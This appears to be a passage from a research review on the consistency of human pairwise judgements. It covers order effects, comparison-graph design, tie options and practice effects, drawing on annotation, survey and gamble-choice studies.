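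Loops also became more common. Only one of the tables with four options contained a loop, compared with 7 of those with six and 30 of those with eight. Much of that increase would have happened even if the students had been just as careful, because a table with eight options has 56 triads in which a loop could occur, while a table with four has only 4. The consistency ratio is less affected by table size because it compares each table with random tables of the same size, so its rise is better evidence that the students' answers became noisier.

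Mazurek and Perzina (2017), in *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, found that the number of objects had no significant effect on the consistency ratio. Their participants, who knew the analytic hierarchy process but not the purpose of the study, compared three to seven objects. Only 3% of the tables were fully consistent, and 36% had a ratio above the limit of 0.10.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In Budapest, the rise for houses was steeper from six to eight options (0.103 to 0.126) than from four to six (0.091 to 0.103), so an experiment that stops at seven options would miss part of the steeper rise. The participants also differed, and people trained in the method may cope better with a long series of numerical judgements. Each class in Budapest worked with only one set size, so differences between the classes may have contributed to the rise. A moderate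 increase with the number of options is plausible, but neither study establishes a threshold.

### When order changes the answers themselves

An order can change what people answer without making them contradict themselves more often. Mazurek, Perzina and colleagues (2023), in *Is the best–worst method path dependent?*, gave 846 students in Czechia and Poland questionnaires about the areas of six shapes. The students compared each shape only with the largest one (a trapezoid) and the smallest one (a circle), estimating how many times bigger one was than the other. There were five versions of the questionnaire, three of which used the same scale and differed only in arrangement:

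| Arrangement | Triangle's estimated share of the total area | Arrow's estimated share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shape first, then smallest | 23.7% | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| Smallest shape first, then largest | 22.6% | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| Largest first, with the shapes in a different order | 24.9% | 10.1% | 17.4% |
| True value | 22.8% | 10.6% | |

The estimated areas differed significantly between the three versions (p < 0.001). On average, students who had the shapes in a different order ranked an L-shape as larger than the square and the arrow, although it was smaller than both. The researchers tested differences in accuracy between scales but not between these three arrangements, so the last column is only suggestive. The experiment also measured whether the answers were right, not whether they agreed with one another. A student's answers could be perfectly consistent even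 if the arrangement pushed every estimate of the triangle upwards.

Studies of annotators show how one answer can influence the next. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017), the researchers reanalysed datasets that online workers had labelled in batches. They predicted each answer from the worker's previous answer and a reference answer for the current item:

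$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{error}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the worker's answer to item $t$ and $G_t$ is the reference, which came from experts or from the average of at least 15 workers. If people judged every item on its own merits, $\beta_1$ would be zero. A positive value means that answers drift towards the previous one, and a negative value means that they move away from it. (For two-way choices, the researchers used a logistic version of the equation.)

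The direction of the effect depended on the task. In one dataset, workers read two sentences and said which event came first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ was −0.57, so the odds of giving a label were 43% lower if the worker had given it to the previous item. Perhaps they expected the labels to even out, as in the gambler's fallacy. When workers rated the quality of translations on a 100-point scale, their scores moved towards the previous score. This effect was small among good workers ($\beta_1$ = 0.03) and much larger among those whose work failed the quality checks ($\beta_1$ = 0.19).

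Among the good workers, the effect also weakened over a batch of 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still working out how to use the scale at first. That fits the comments of the students who felt they should become harsher as they went along.

Even a small effect can matter when everyone sees the items in the same order. In a single worker's scores, translations that followed a poor one were rated 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a good one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers had just read the same previous translation. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the influence of the previous item differs from worker to worker and tends to cancel out in the average.

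Randomising doesn't make any one worker more consistent, though, and it can make them look less so. If a person sees a pair again in exactly the same sequence, the previous item pushes their answer in the same direction both times, so the repeat check doesn't detect this effect. If the sequence is different the second time, the previous item may push their answer the other way and cause a reversal. To measure how much order contributes to reversals, experimenters would therefore need to repeat some pairs in the same sequence and others in a new one. The study of rough rankings collected some of the data needed, because its experts answered every pair in three orders, but it doesn't report how often they changed their minds about which criterion was more important.

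*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives an example of how order could affect consistency. Annotators scored how subjective texts were, each in their own random order, and later scored texts again. In the second round, one annotator noticed that a run of highly subjective texts made them more sensitive to objectivity, so they tended to score the next texts lower than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, not a measured effect, but *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) also found that annotators' judgements changed with the order of the items. The layout of the questions can also affect judgements. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that annotators who judged tweets for both hate speech and offensive language gave significantly different labels when the two questions were on separate screens instead of one.

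All of these annotation studies asked for labels or scores on single items. The survey on AI regulation is closer to preference collection, because people chose between two proposals. It had three blocks of three pairs each, about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The order of the blocks was random for each person. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

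People's preference for government authority was 4.0 percentage points stronger in the second block they saw than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Their preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the third block. These shifts are about as large as the preferences, which averaged roughly 3 points across the survey. Because the blocks appeared in random order, the differences can't be due to the topics, and with so many participants they are unlikely to be due to chance.

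The stronger preference in later blocks seems more likely to come from people giving more weight to who makes the rules after seeing a few proposals than from their answering less randomly as they warmed up. If they had been answering less randomly, their strongest preference, for safety over innovation, should have grown too. That preference averaged 12 points and did not change significantly from block to block. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask anyone about the same pair of proposals in two different blocks, so we can't tell from their survey whether individuals would have reversed their choices.

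## How does the choice of pairs determine which inconsistencies can be seen?

The Budapest students compared every option with every other, so any loop in their preferences had a chance to appear. This is rarely practical, because 20 options already make 190 pairs. Leaving out pairs limits which contradictions can be found. If someone never compares A with C, their answers can't form a loop among A, B and C, even if their preferences do.

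A comparison graph shows these limits. Each option is a point, and a line joins each pair of options that someone compares. Preferences can form a loop only where the lines form a closed path.

### Four ways to compare six options

Suppose an annotator judges six AI answers, A to F. The researcher could ask about three separate pairs (AB, CD and EF), a star (A against each of the others), a ring (AB, BC, CD, DE, EF and FA) or all 15 pairs. The last two columns of the table give the probability of at least one loop for two imaginary annotators, one who tosses a coin for every pair and one who has a fixed order of preference but makes an error on 20% of pairs.

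| Design | Comparisons | Triads tested | Loop from coin tosses | Loop with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Star | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ring | 6 | 0 | 3% | 1–7% |
| All pairs | 15 | 20 | 98% | 86% |

Each annotator behaves the same way in every row. A team that switched from all 15 pairs to a star would stop finding loops, even if its annotators had started choosing at random.

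The ring is a particularly poor test. It shows a loop only if all six answers run the same way round, which happens in 2 of the 64 possible sets of answers. If the ring follows the annotator's true order, a single error on F against A completes a loop. The annotator with 20% errors therefore produces one 7% of the time, more often than the coin-tosser, who produces one 3% of the time. If the researcher rearranges the items so that three of the true preferences run each way round, a loop takes three errors, and the same annotator produces one less than 1% of the time.

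A ring is more useful if people also state how many times better one option is than the other. The stated ratios should multiply to 1 around the ring, so any other product reveals an inconsistency. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) use the number of spare answers. For a connected graph, this is the number of pairs minus the number of options, plus 1. The star has none, the ring has one and the full set has ten. With no spare answers, the fitted scores reproduce every answer exactly, so the analyst can't use them to estimate the error rate. Asking about each pair in the star twice would still reveal reversals.

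Some designs include triads but make loops unlikely. In the best–worst method, which Csató and Bozóki (2026) describe in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, a person picks the best and worst options and then compares each of them with every other option. Six options need nine comparisons, which contain four triads, each made up of the best option, the worst option and one other. If the person's answers respect their initial picks, the best option beats the other one, which beats the worst, so there is no loop and only the stated strengths of preference can conflict.

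### Rankings and inferred answers

A researcher can also ask an annotator to rank six answers from best to worst, then derive all 15 pairwise preferences from the ranking. Developers sometimes do this to train language models. Preferences derived from a single ranking can't contain a loop, so their Kendall coefficient is always 1, even if the annotator ranked the answers at random.

Sorting procedures save effort in a similar way. Hui and Berberich, in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, explain that transitivity lets researchers judge search results with far fewer comparisons. Twelve documents make 66 pairs, but the standard method merge sort ranks them with at most 33 comparisons. Once a judge has preferred A to B and B to C, merge sort skips the comparison of A with C, which is the only one that could have revealed a loop among the three.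 Data collected this way will look transitive even if the judge's preferences are not, so a researcher who wants to justify the shortcut has to test it on pairs it would skip.

### How missing pairs affect the scores

The comparison graph also determines how precisely an analyst can estimate scores. With three separate pairs, no comparisons link A to C, so the analyst can't use the data to place them on a common scale. Scores are unique only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons joins any two options.

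For connected graphs, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use a comparison with electrical circuits. Suppose people state ratios, and the errors in the logarithms of those ratios are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The error variance of the estimated difference between options $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{x}_i - \hat{x}_j) = \sigma^2 R_{ij}$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the estimated score of option $i$ on a logarithmic scale, and $R_{ij}$ is the electrical resistance between options $i$ and $j$ if every comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1. In the star, B and C are connected only through A, so $R$ is 2 and the errors of two comparisons add up. In the ring, A and B are connected by a direct wire and a detour of five wires, so $R$ is 5/6. With all 15 pairs, $R$ is 1/3 for any two options.

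The full set also has more questions, so it is fairer to compare the designs with the same number of answers. With 30 answers, a researcher could ask each pair in the star six times, each pair in the ring five times, or all 15 pairs twice. If errors on repeated questions are independent, the error variance averages $0.28\sigma^2$ for the star, $0.23\sigma^2$ for the ring and $0.17\sigma^2$ for the full set. Spreading the answers over all the pairs therefore gives more precise scores and a chance to find loops.

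Alsan, Prasad and Tan (2017), in *Lower Bounds on the Bayes Risk of the Bayesian BTL Model*, reach a partly different conclusion for the Bradley–Terry model. They derive a lower bound on the error in the scores that applies to any method. For a fixed number of comparisons, this bound is lowest when every option appears equally often, as in both the ring and the full set. Among graphs with no closed path, it is lowest for a chain (A with B, B with C, and so on) and highest for a star.

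By the resistance measure, though, a chain of six options is less precise than a star, with an average $R$ of 2.33 against 1.67, because its ends are five steps apart. The floor by Alsan and colleagues concerns each option's own score, given assumptions about where scores usually lie, while resistance concerns the differences between options. We also can't tell from a floor how close any actual method comes to it. So their result strongly supports giving options equal numbers of appearances but only weakly supports choosing a chain. Earlier work that Calvo Pascual and Mazurek review recommends graphs in which options appear about equally often and any two are only a few steps apart.

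### Checking a block before it is finished

If software could detect a conflict as soon as it arose, the person could correct a slip while they still remembered the question. But it is hard to decide how much inconsistency is too much when most of the answers are missing. Analysts usually fill the gaps with the numbers that make the table most consistent. This also makes random answers look consistent, so the usual limit is too lenient for an unfinished table.

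*Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021) recalculates the average inconsistency of random tables with different numbers of gaps. For six options, the average index is 1.249 when all 15 answers are present, but 0.271 when only seven are. The consistency ratio divides a table's index by this average, so with seven answers the corrected ratio is 4.6 times the uncorrected one.

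Their example is a student from the Budapest experiment who compared six summer houses in Ross's order. These were the first seven answers:

| Answer | House preferred | Over | How many times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | House 1 | House 2 | 2 |
| 2 | House 6 | House 4 | 3 |
| 3 | House 1 | House 5 | 7 |
| 4 | House 2 | House 3 | 5 |
| 5 | House 5 | House 6 | 3 |
| 6 | House 1 | House 3 | 7 |
| 7 | House 2 | House 4 | 7 |

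The sixth answer is the first that can conflict with the others, and the conflict is mild, because answers 1 and 4 imply that house 1 is 10 times as good as house 3. The seventh answer creates a larger conflict, because answers 1, 3, 5 and 2 imply that house 2 is ½ × 7 × 3 × 3 = 31.5 times as good as house 4, but the student said 7. The corrected ratio jumped above the limit of 0.10 at this answer, while the uncorrected ratio stayed below it throughout.

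Ágoston and Csató conclude that the student should reconsider the seventh comparison. However, the scale stops at 9, so the student couldn't have answered 31.5. The problem may lie in the earlier answers, which implied a value beyond the scale. The student's complete set of answers also contains no loops and is within the usual limit for inconsistency. Such a warning can show that some numbers don't fit together, but not which one is wrong, and it doesn't mean that the person is confused about which house they prefer.

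The students' inconsistency rose almost in a straight line as they filled in their tables, but so does the average for random tables. Relative to random answers, the students were therefore roughly as inconsistent early in the block as at the end, which is further evidence against growing fatigue.

### Consistent within groups but not across them

A design can include every pair within some triads but leave out the pairs that link one triad to another. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked members of an Israeli survey panel for their ideal division of a public budget among three areas. In one of their polls, 76 people then chose between budgets that differed from this ideal. One group contained three extreme budgets, each giving 80% to one area and 10% to each of the others. Three more groups contained the same extremes mixed with 25%,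 50% or 75% of the person's ideal budget. Participants compared all three pairs within each group and had to choose one budget each time.

Of the 76 participants, 69 (91%) gave transitive answers in all four groups. Answers chosen by coin toss would be transitive in all four groups 32% of the time. Only 26 participants (34%) kept the same order in all four groups, for example by always preferring the budget that leaned towards the first area.

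The other 50 didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because the budgets in different groups were different options. Someone might favour education when the alternatives are extreme but defence when they are close to the ideal. Keeping the same order is also a demanding test, since one changed answer fails it. On average, 81% of the choices between mixed budgets matched the order predicted from the extreme budgets.

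The comparison graph consists of four separate triangles, so the poll tested only four of the 220 possible triads among the 12 budgets. It could not detect a loop that ran through budgets from different groups. Amster and colleagues also removed people who failed to choose their own ideal budget when it appeared in a pair. This excluded more than a third of responses across all the polls, so the 91% describes only attentive participants.

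### When earlier answers determine the next pair

Many surveys use a person's earlier answers to choose the next pair. Asking about close options saves effort because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between two evenly matched options gives about five times as much information about the difference in their scores as a choice that goes the same way 95% of the time.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated a rule for finding the best option that re-ranks the options after each answer and then selects the highest-ranked pair not yet compared. With 15 options and moderate error, 45 comparisons found the best option in 75.2% of runs, while all 105 found it in 76.1%. However, this rule breaks the resistance formula's assumption that the researcher fixed the graph in advance, because a lucky early answer can change which pairs are compared next.

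Adaptive pairing also makes raw counts of inconsistency hard to interpret. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, asked 3,510 US academics which journals and conferences they would rather publish in. Each person selected a set of venues, usually somewhere in the teens, and made 46 comparisons on average. The software chose pairs in three rounds:

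1. It paired the venues at random.
2. It paired winners with winners until only one was undefeated, and losers with losers until only one had never won.
3. It paired any venue with fewer than three comparisons with the closest venue in the person's ranking so far.

People could continue after that, and about 300 compared every pair. Their data show that this procedure approached the final ranking faster than a random order would have.

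The procedure affects how many loops can occur. With 16 venues and no ties, the first two rounds take 8 + 7 + 7 = 22 comparisons. These comparisons can't form a loop, however the person answers, because no first-round loser beats a first-round winner in these rounds and no venue is compared again after it drops out of its knockout. The third round makes loops more likely because it concentrates on closely matched venues, where people make more errors.

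Van Buskirk and colleagues fitted a ranking to each person's answers and found that 3.3% of the answers disagreed with it. For 55.7% of respondents, every answer agreed with the ranking. When an answer disagreed, the higher-ranked venue in the pair had an average position of 0.51, on a scale from 0 (the person's least favourite) to 1 (their favourite).

The average of 0.51 has to be compared with a baseline that reflects how the software picked pairs. The researchers therefore simulated people who answered randomly but went through the same three rounds and declared ties as often as the real respondents. The simulated average was 0.60. The real average is lower, so people seem to be less certain about venues they like less. If the software had picked pairs at random from evenly spaced positions, the higher of the two would average about 0.67, so the pairing procedure accounts for nearly half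 of the gap between 0.67 and 0.51.

We can't tell from the 3.3% alone how far the academics' answers were from chance. The ranking comes from the same answers it is compared with, so even random answers fit it fairly well. If someone tosses a coin for each of the three pairs among three options, on average only 8% of the answers disagree with the best-fitting ranking. With 46 answers about a larger set, coin tosses would almost certainly disagree much more often, so the academics were probably very consistent.

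A choice can also disagree with the ranking without being part of a loop. The ranking method treats every choice as a lead of one point and finds the scores that best fit these leads. Csató and Bozóki give an example with seven options and 11 answers, none of which form a loop. Option 1 beats options 2, 6 and 7 and never loses, but it scores 0.69 while option 2 scores 0.73. This is because options 6 and 7 are at the bottom of the ranking, and a lead of only one point over them pulls option 1 down. An analyst would count the choice of option 1 over option 2 as inconsistent, although the person never contradicted themselves.

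### Allowing ties

Researchers also decide which answers people can give. Hui and Berberich had online workers judge which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. In one version the workers had to choose a page, while in the other they could also call the two pages equivalent. The researchers used 12 queries with 12 pages each and collected judgements on all 66 pairs per query. At least three workers judged each pair, and their answers were combined by a weighted majority vote.

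| Version | Triads | Transitive | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | All | 96% | 75% |
| Ties allowed | All | 75% | 48% |
| Ties allowed | No ties | 98% | 75% |
| Ties allowed | One tie | 90% | 50% |
| Ties allowed | Two or three ties | 32% | 14% |

The last column is calculated as if each available answer were equally likely. Part of the drop from 96% to 75% comes from this lower chance level. Most of the rest comes from how the test treats ties. If A ties with B and B ties with C, the triad counts as transitive only if A also ties with C. About four fifths of all violations in the version with ties were triads in which two pairs tied and the third did not.

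These violations can occur when page A is slightly more relevant than B, and B slightly more relevant than C. A worker who finds both differences too small to matter can still see that A is better than C, and these judgements do not form a loop. When no pair in the triad tied, violations were rarer than under forced choice. The results therefore do not show that the option to declare a tie made people's preferences more circular.

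The results also describe the workers' combined votes rather than any one person's, because a worker rarely judged all three pairs in a triad. In an earlier study that Hui and Berberich cite, six trained judges each compared all the pages for a query, and 99% of triads were transitive under forced choice.

The tie option made no statistically significant difference to workers' speed, with or without reading time. After reading the pages and clicking a button to answer, workers took an average of 1.8 seconds when they had to choose and 2.1 seconds when they could declare a tie. Including reading time, the averages were 34 and 32 seconds, respectively.

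Workers agreed with one another less when they could call a pair a tie, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.50 when they could not. They disagreed mainly about how small a difference had to be to count as a tie. When the researchers merged the two non-tie answers, leaving only "tie" and "not a tie", kappa fell to 0.07.

Hui and Berberich checked the votes against relevance grades from trained judges at TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines. Where the trained judges had given two pages different grades, forced votes favoured the better page 81% of the time. With ties allowed, 62% of votes favoured the better page, 7% favoured the worse page and 31% were ties. Splitting those ties by coin toss would put the better page ahead 77% of the time, so forcing a choice seems to get a little more information from people who would otherwise have called a tie.

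Hui and Berberich conclude that forced choices are of higher quality, with a kappa of 0.53 against the TREC grades, compared with 0.42 when ties are allowed. But this result depends on how they handle the pairs that the trained judges graded equally, which are more than a quarter of all pairs. A forced choice can't match a tie, so they assumed that the forced votes agreed with TREC on half of these pairs. Without that assumption, the kappa for forced choices is 0.36, which is lower than when ties are allowed.

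## Do people become more consistent with practice?

Practice could make people more or less consistent. Someone who answers 150 comparisons in a row may work out what they like, but they may also get tired or avoid thinking by following a rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. Fatigue should make them contradict themselves more often, while following a rule should reduce contradictions. An increase in consistency can therefore come from clearer preferences or from rule-following, and many experiments on practice measure only consistency.

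### One long series of comparisons

Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, examined a large set of choices among private goods, sums of money and public goods (things many people share, such as clean air). Each person saw the pairs in a random order and became faster and more consistent as they went along. Their choices were slightly less reliable when a pair included a public good, and more reliable when they compared a good with money than with another good.

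Two members of the team, Peterson and Brown, had published an experiment of this kind in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison* (1998). Kingsley (2006) reanalysed its data in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*. The data came from 327 students at Colorado State University, who chose among ten goods and eleven sums of money between $1 and $700. The goods included a $15 restaurant meal, a $500 airline voucher, a 2,000-acre wildlife refuge and more parking on campus. Each student made 155 choices, comparing every good with every other good (45 pairs) and with every sum (110 pairs).

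The choices were hypothetical, so the students never saw outcomes they could learn from. Each pair also appeared only once in this main series, so the students couldn't become more consistent by remembering an earlier answer to the same pair.

To find inconsistent answers without repeating every pair, the researchers ranked each student's 21 options by how many times the student had chosen them. They flagged an answer as inconsistent if the student had picked the lower-ranked option. They flagged 3,688 of the 50,685 answers (7.3%), or about 11 per student. In simulations, only about 72% of the answers this method flagged were real errors.

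The share of flagged answers fell over the series. In Kingsley's fitted model, when neither option was a public good and the two were one win apart in the student's ranking, the probability of an inconsistent answer fell from about 28% at the start to about 19% at the end. For options five wins apart, it fell from about 7% to about 4%.

However, the ranking comes from all 155 answers, which makes the decline harder to interpret. Suppose a student settles on a clear order of preference after 30 answers. The remaining 125 answers then mostly determine the ranking, and any early answer that disagrees with it counts as inconsistent. The decline would look the same whether the early answers were random or reflected a preference the student later abandoned.

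After the last of the 155 pairs, the computer repeated all the flagged pairs and ten of the others, without telling the students that the repeats had begun. (*PAIRCOMP*, the USDA Forest Service's free program for such experiments, does the same and chooses the ten at random.) Students switched 61% of their flagged answers but only 9% of the others. If we weight these rates by how common each kind of answer was, we can estimate that repeating the whole series would have reversed about 13% of answers, close to the 13.5% that Birnbaum found within blocks of gambles.

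Kingsley concludes that the students were trying to express their real preferences rather than just match their earlier answers. The switches rule out simple copying, but they aren't evidence that practice helped. Flagged answers are the most likely to be slips, so a second attempt would often differ even if the student had learned nothing. If 72% of the flagged answers were wrong, and students made errors on a quarter of these difficult pairs the second time, they would switch 61% of the flagged answers.

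### Learning, fatigue or a shortcut

Kingsley and Brown (2010), in *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison experiments*, attribute the improvement to people learning their own preferences. In the version of the model that Kingsley published in 2006, each option has a fixed value to the person, who perceives it imperfectly. Every time they see the option, they draw a value at random from a normal distribution around the true one, and they choose the option with the higher draw. If A and B have true values $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$, and the draws have standard deviation $\sigma$, then

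$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_A - \alpha_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Practice leaves the true values alone and reduces $\sigma$, so the person distinguishes the options more reliably. In a Bradley–Terry model, the same change would appear as wider gaps between the scores, with the order unchanged.

Kingsley let $\sigma$ depend on the position $j$ of the question in the series:

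$$\sigma(j) = \lambda + \frac{\beta}{j}$$

If $\beta$ is positive, the noise starts high and falls towards $\lambda$. The estimates, in dollars, were $\lambda = 370$ and $\beta = 334$ for public goods, and $\lambda = 203$ and $\beta = 305$ for private goods. For example, a student might value a good at $300 and have to choose between it and $100 in cash. The value of cash is certain, so only the value of the good varies.

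| | 1st answer | 10th answer | 155th answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good: $\sigma$ | $704 | $403 | $372 |
| Public good: chance of choosing it over $100 | 61% | 69% | 70% |
| Private good: $\sigma$ | $508 | $234 | $205 |
| Private good: chance of choosing it over $100 | 65% | 80% | 84% |

By this estimate, about 90% of the reduction in noise came by the tenth answer. But the formula forces most of the change to come early. It also can't represent noise that falls and then rises, so it would miss students who learned at first and got tired later. Kingsley chose it because estimates from separate parts of the series suggested that noise fell and then levelled off. People also use their first few answers to get used to the screen and the descriptions, so part of the early improvement may have little to do with learning what they want.

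The model also assumes that all students have the same value for each good, so its $\sigma$ includes differences in taste between students as well as noise within each student's answers. It further assumes that the true values stay constant throughout the series. If students began to use a shortcut, such as taking any sum above $100, their answers would become more predictable, and this could wrongly appear as learning in the model's estimates.

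To try to confirm the learning explanation, Kingsley took each flagged answer that a student had switched and replaced it with the new answer. In the corrected data, $\sigma$ no longer changed significantly over the series. This fits the explanation, but the test is weak because flagged answers were more common early on, so correcting them would flatten the trend whatever had caused the early inconsistency.

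Fatigue may have been present too, because a falling $\sigma$ shows only that learning had the larger effect. Kingsley describes a survey by the economists Savage and Waldman in which fatigue had the larger effect. People chose repeatedly between options described by several attributes. Those who answered online became noisier as the survey went on, while the noise stayed constant among those who answered by post. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result shows that practice doesn't always make people more consistent. The Budapest students showed no sign of growing fatigue over as many as 28 comparisons.

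The difficulty of each question probably also matters. Kingsley cites DeShazo and Fermo, who found that choices became noisier when people had more options and attributes to consider. Choosing between a restaurant meal and $50 takes much less effort than reading two long AI answers, so the students' 155 choices are a poor guide to how many comparisons an annotator can make before tiring.

### Answering the same questions again

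Asking people the same questions several times measures their consistency directly, without having to infer it from a ranking. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey (2001) tested whether the noise in people's choices between gambles fades with experience, which would make it clear which theory of choice describes them best. Participants faced the same set of choices five times, in a new random order each time. For some, the noise did fade, but for others it stayed high and their underlying preferences remained hard to identify. On average, 89.8% of answers matched from one round to the next, and this figure tended to rise, though an average increase can hide people who don't improve at all.

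Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, built on Hey's design. In their first experiment, 155 people (after exclusions) went through 50 pairs of gambles four times in one sitting, choosing one gamble from each pair. Most of the pairs were taken or adapted from Hey's set. In the second, 28 people went through 75 different pairs twelve times, in three sessions on separate days within a week. In both experiments, participants didn't learn the result of any gamble until the end, when the experimenters paid out one randomly selected choice.

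People became slightly more consistent with experience in both experiments. Across all comparisons between rounds, their answers matched 80.7% of the time in the first experiment and 76.0% in the second. Based on the fitted trends, someone in the first experiment whose answers matched 80% of the time between the first two rounds would reach about 83% between the last two. In the second, someone who started at 76% would reach about 81% by the end of the week.

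Answers also matched less often when the rounds were further apart, as they did in Birnbaum's 30 blocks. People's answers became more consistent from one round to the next, but slowly moved away from their earliest ones. A researcher who compared only the first and last rounds would see the two trends combined, and could wrongly conclude that practice had no effect.

Participants could have remembered earlier answers. But if they had relied on memory for particular pairs, they should have reversed more choices after a night's break than after a few minutes. After allowing for the number of rounds in between, Spicer and colleagues found strong evidence that it made no difference whether two rounds were in the same session or different ones. Individual answers would also have been difficult to memorise, because each round had 50 or more pairs of similar-looking gambles.

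The experiments also tested the effect of question order, which the annotation studies had not done. Each participant saw the pairs in two fixed orders, so some rounds repeated an earlier sequence exactly and others did not. Participants were no more consistent when the sequence was the same. In the first experiment, rounds with the same order were always two rounds apart, so this gap could have hidden a benefit. The second experiment varied the gap and still found no benefit. In its Bayesian analysis, the data were about 200 times as probable if matching the order had no effect as if it had one.

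This is compatible with the finding that translation raters drift towards their previous score. Spicer and colleagues suggest that the previous item may matter more when people put a value on a single item than when they choose between two. A small influence might also change a score on a 100-point scale but not a choice.

### What people became consistent about

In these experiments, the researchers could also check whether people's choices moved towards a recognised standard. The simplest one for gambles is expected value, the average payout if the gamble were repeated many times. Here is an invented pair in the format of the first experiment:

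| | Chance of £1 | Chance of £3 | Chance of £5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | 1/8 | 6/8 | 1/8 | £3.00 |
| Riskier gamble | 3/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | £3.25 |

Someone who always picks the safer gamble is just as consistent as someone who always picks the riskier one, although only the second person follows expected value. In the first experiment, participants' agreement with expected value fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points per round, and it fell for 88% of them. Meanwhile, their agreement with a simple rule, taking the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst prize, rose by 2.2 points per round.

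In the second experiment, the gambles in a pair no longer shared the same prizes. Agreement with expected value didn't change significantly, but participants increasingly chose the gamble whose worst prize was better. Spicer and colleagues think both patterns may reflect a growing wish to avoid bad outcomes, though they call this speculative.

The fall in agreement with expected value in the first experiment suggests that many participants changed how they chose, rather than just making fewer errors. If someone's settled preferences agree with expected value on 70% of pairs, 62% of their choices will agree with it at a 20% error rate, and 66% at a 10% error rate. Less noise alone should therefore increase agreement for anyone whose settled preferences follow expected value on more than half of pairs. It could reduce agreement only for participants whose settled preferences went against expected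 value on most pairs from the start. Kingsley and Brown's model has fixed values and shrinking noise, so it doesn't allow for a change in how people choose.

Choosing safer gambles isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person may reasonably give up 25p on average to reduce the risk of ending up with £1. Spicer and colleagues allowed for this with a measure called expected utility, which uses a curve fitted to how each person valued larger and smaller prizes. It described people's choices better than the other rules, but their choices didn't clearly move towards it or away from it in either experiment. The researchers fitted one curve per person for the whole experiment, so the measure would be imprecise for anyone whose attitude to risk was changing.

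*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) is more favourable to practice, finding that participants became more consistent as they repeated the same choices. It asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 menus, each shown five times without feedback. Each menu contained two, three or four lotteries from a set of seven. Participants could avoid or postpone a choice at a small expected cost, but they did so rarely and about equally often throughout, so the improvement didn't come from skipping more of the hard questions.

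Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether a person's choices within a round were consistent with each other, rather than whether answers matched between rounds. In the last round, 57.5% of people made choices that all fitted a single ranking of the lotteries. For 40%, the choices also fitted expected utility theory, which requires people to treat probabilities and risk in a coherent way. Both figures were nearly twice as high as in the first round. Everyone saw the menus presented the same way in the first and last rounds, so presentation can't explain the increase. Decision times also fell.

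The near-doubling can't be compared directly with the few percentage points in Spicer and colleagues' experiments, because the measures are different. A fairly small drop in the chance of a slip on each choice can move many people from inconsistent to consistent, since one slip in 15 choices can be enough to spoil a ranking. If people have an 8% chance of a slip on each menu, 29% of them will make none in all 15. If the chance falls to 4%, that share rises to 54%. Some slips produce a different but still coherent ranking, so the real error rates could be higher.

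With only 15 menus and seven lotteries, participants may well have recognised questions from earlier rounds. But memory of earlier answers can't explain the improvement by itself. Participants whose first-round answers formed a loop had to change at least one answer to become coherent, because repeating them all from memory would have produced the same loop.

The people who became more consistent also did better on tests of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent. This fits the idea that people were working something out as they went along. They may have worked out their preferences, but they may equally have found a simple rule to apply to every menu, which can also produce a coherent ranking.

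### When practice improves the judgement itself

To separate better judgement from a well-rehearsed rule, we need questions on which one option is better whatever the person's tastes. *Risky decision making*, a study of transitivity in choices between gambles, describes a pair that many undergraduates get wrong. Gamble A pays $96 with a probability of 90%, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%. Gamble B pays $96 with 85%, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%. Gamble B looks attractive because two of its three prizes are large, but it is never the better bet:

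| Chance of winning at least | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| $96 | 90% | 85% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $12 | 100% | 100% |

Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, however they feel about risk. Choosing B violates a principle called stochastic dominance. In the experiment, such violations became much less common with practice. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, too, fewer people violated dominance in the last round than in the first, even though nobody told them when they were wrong.

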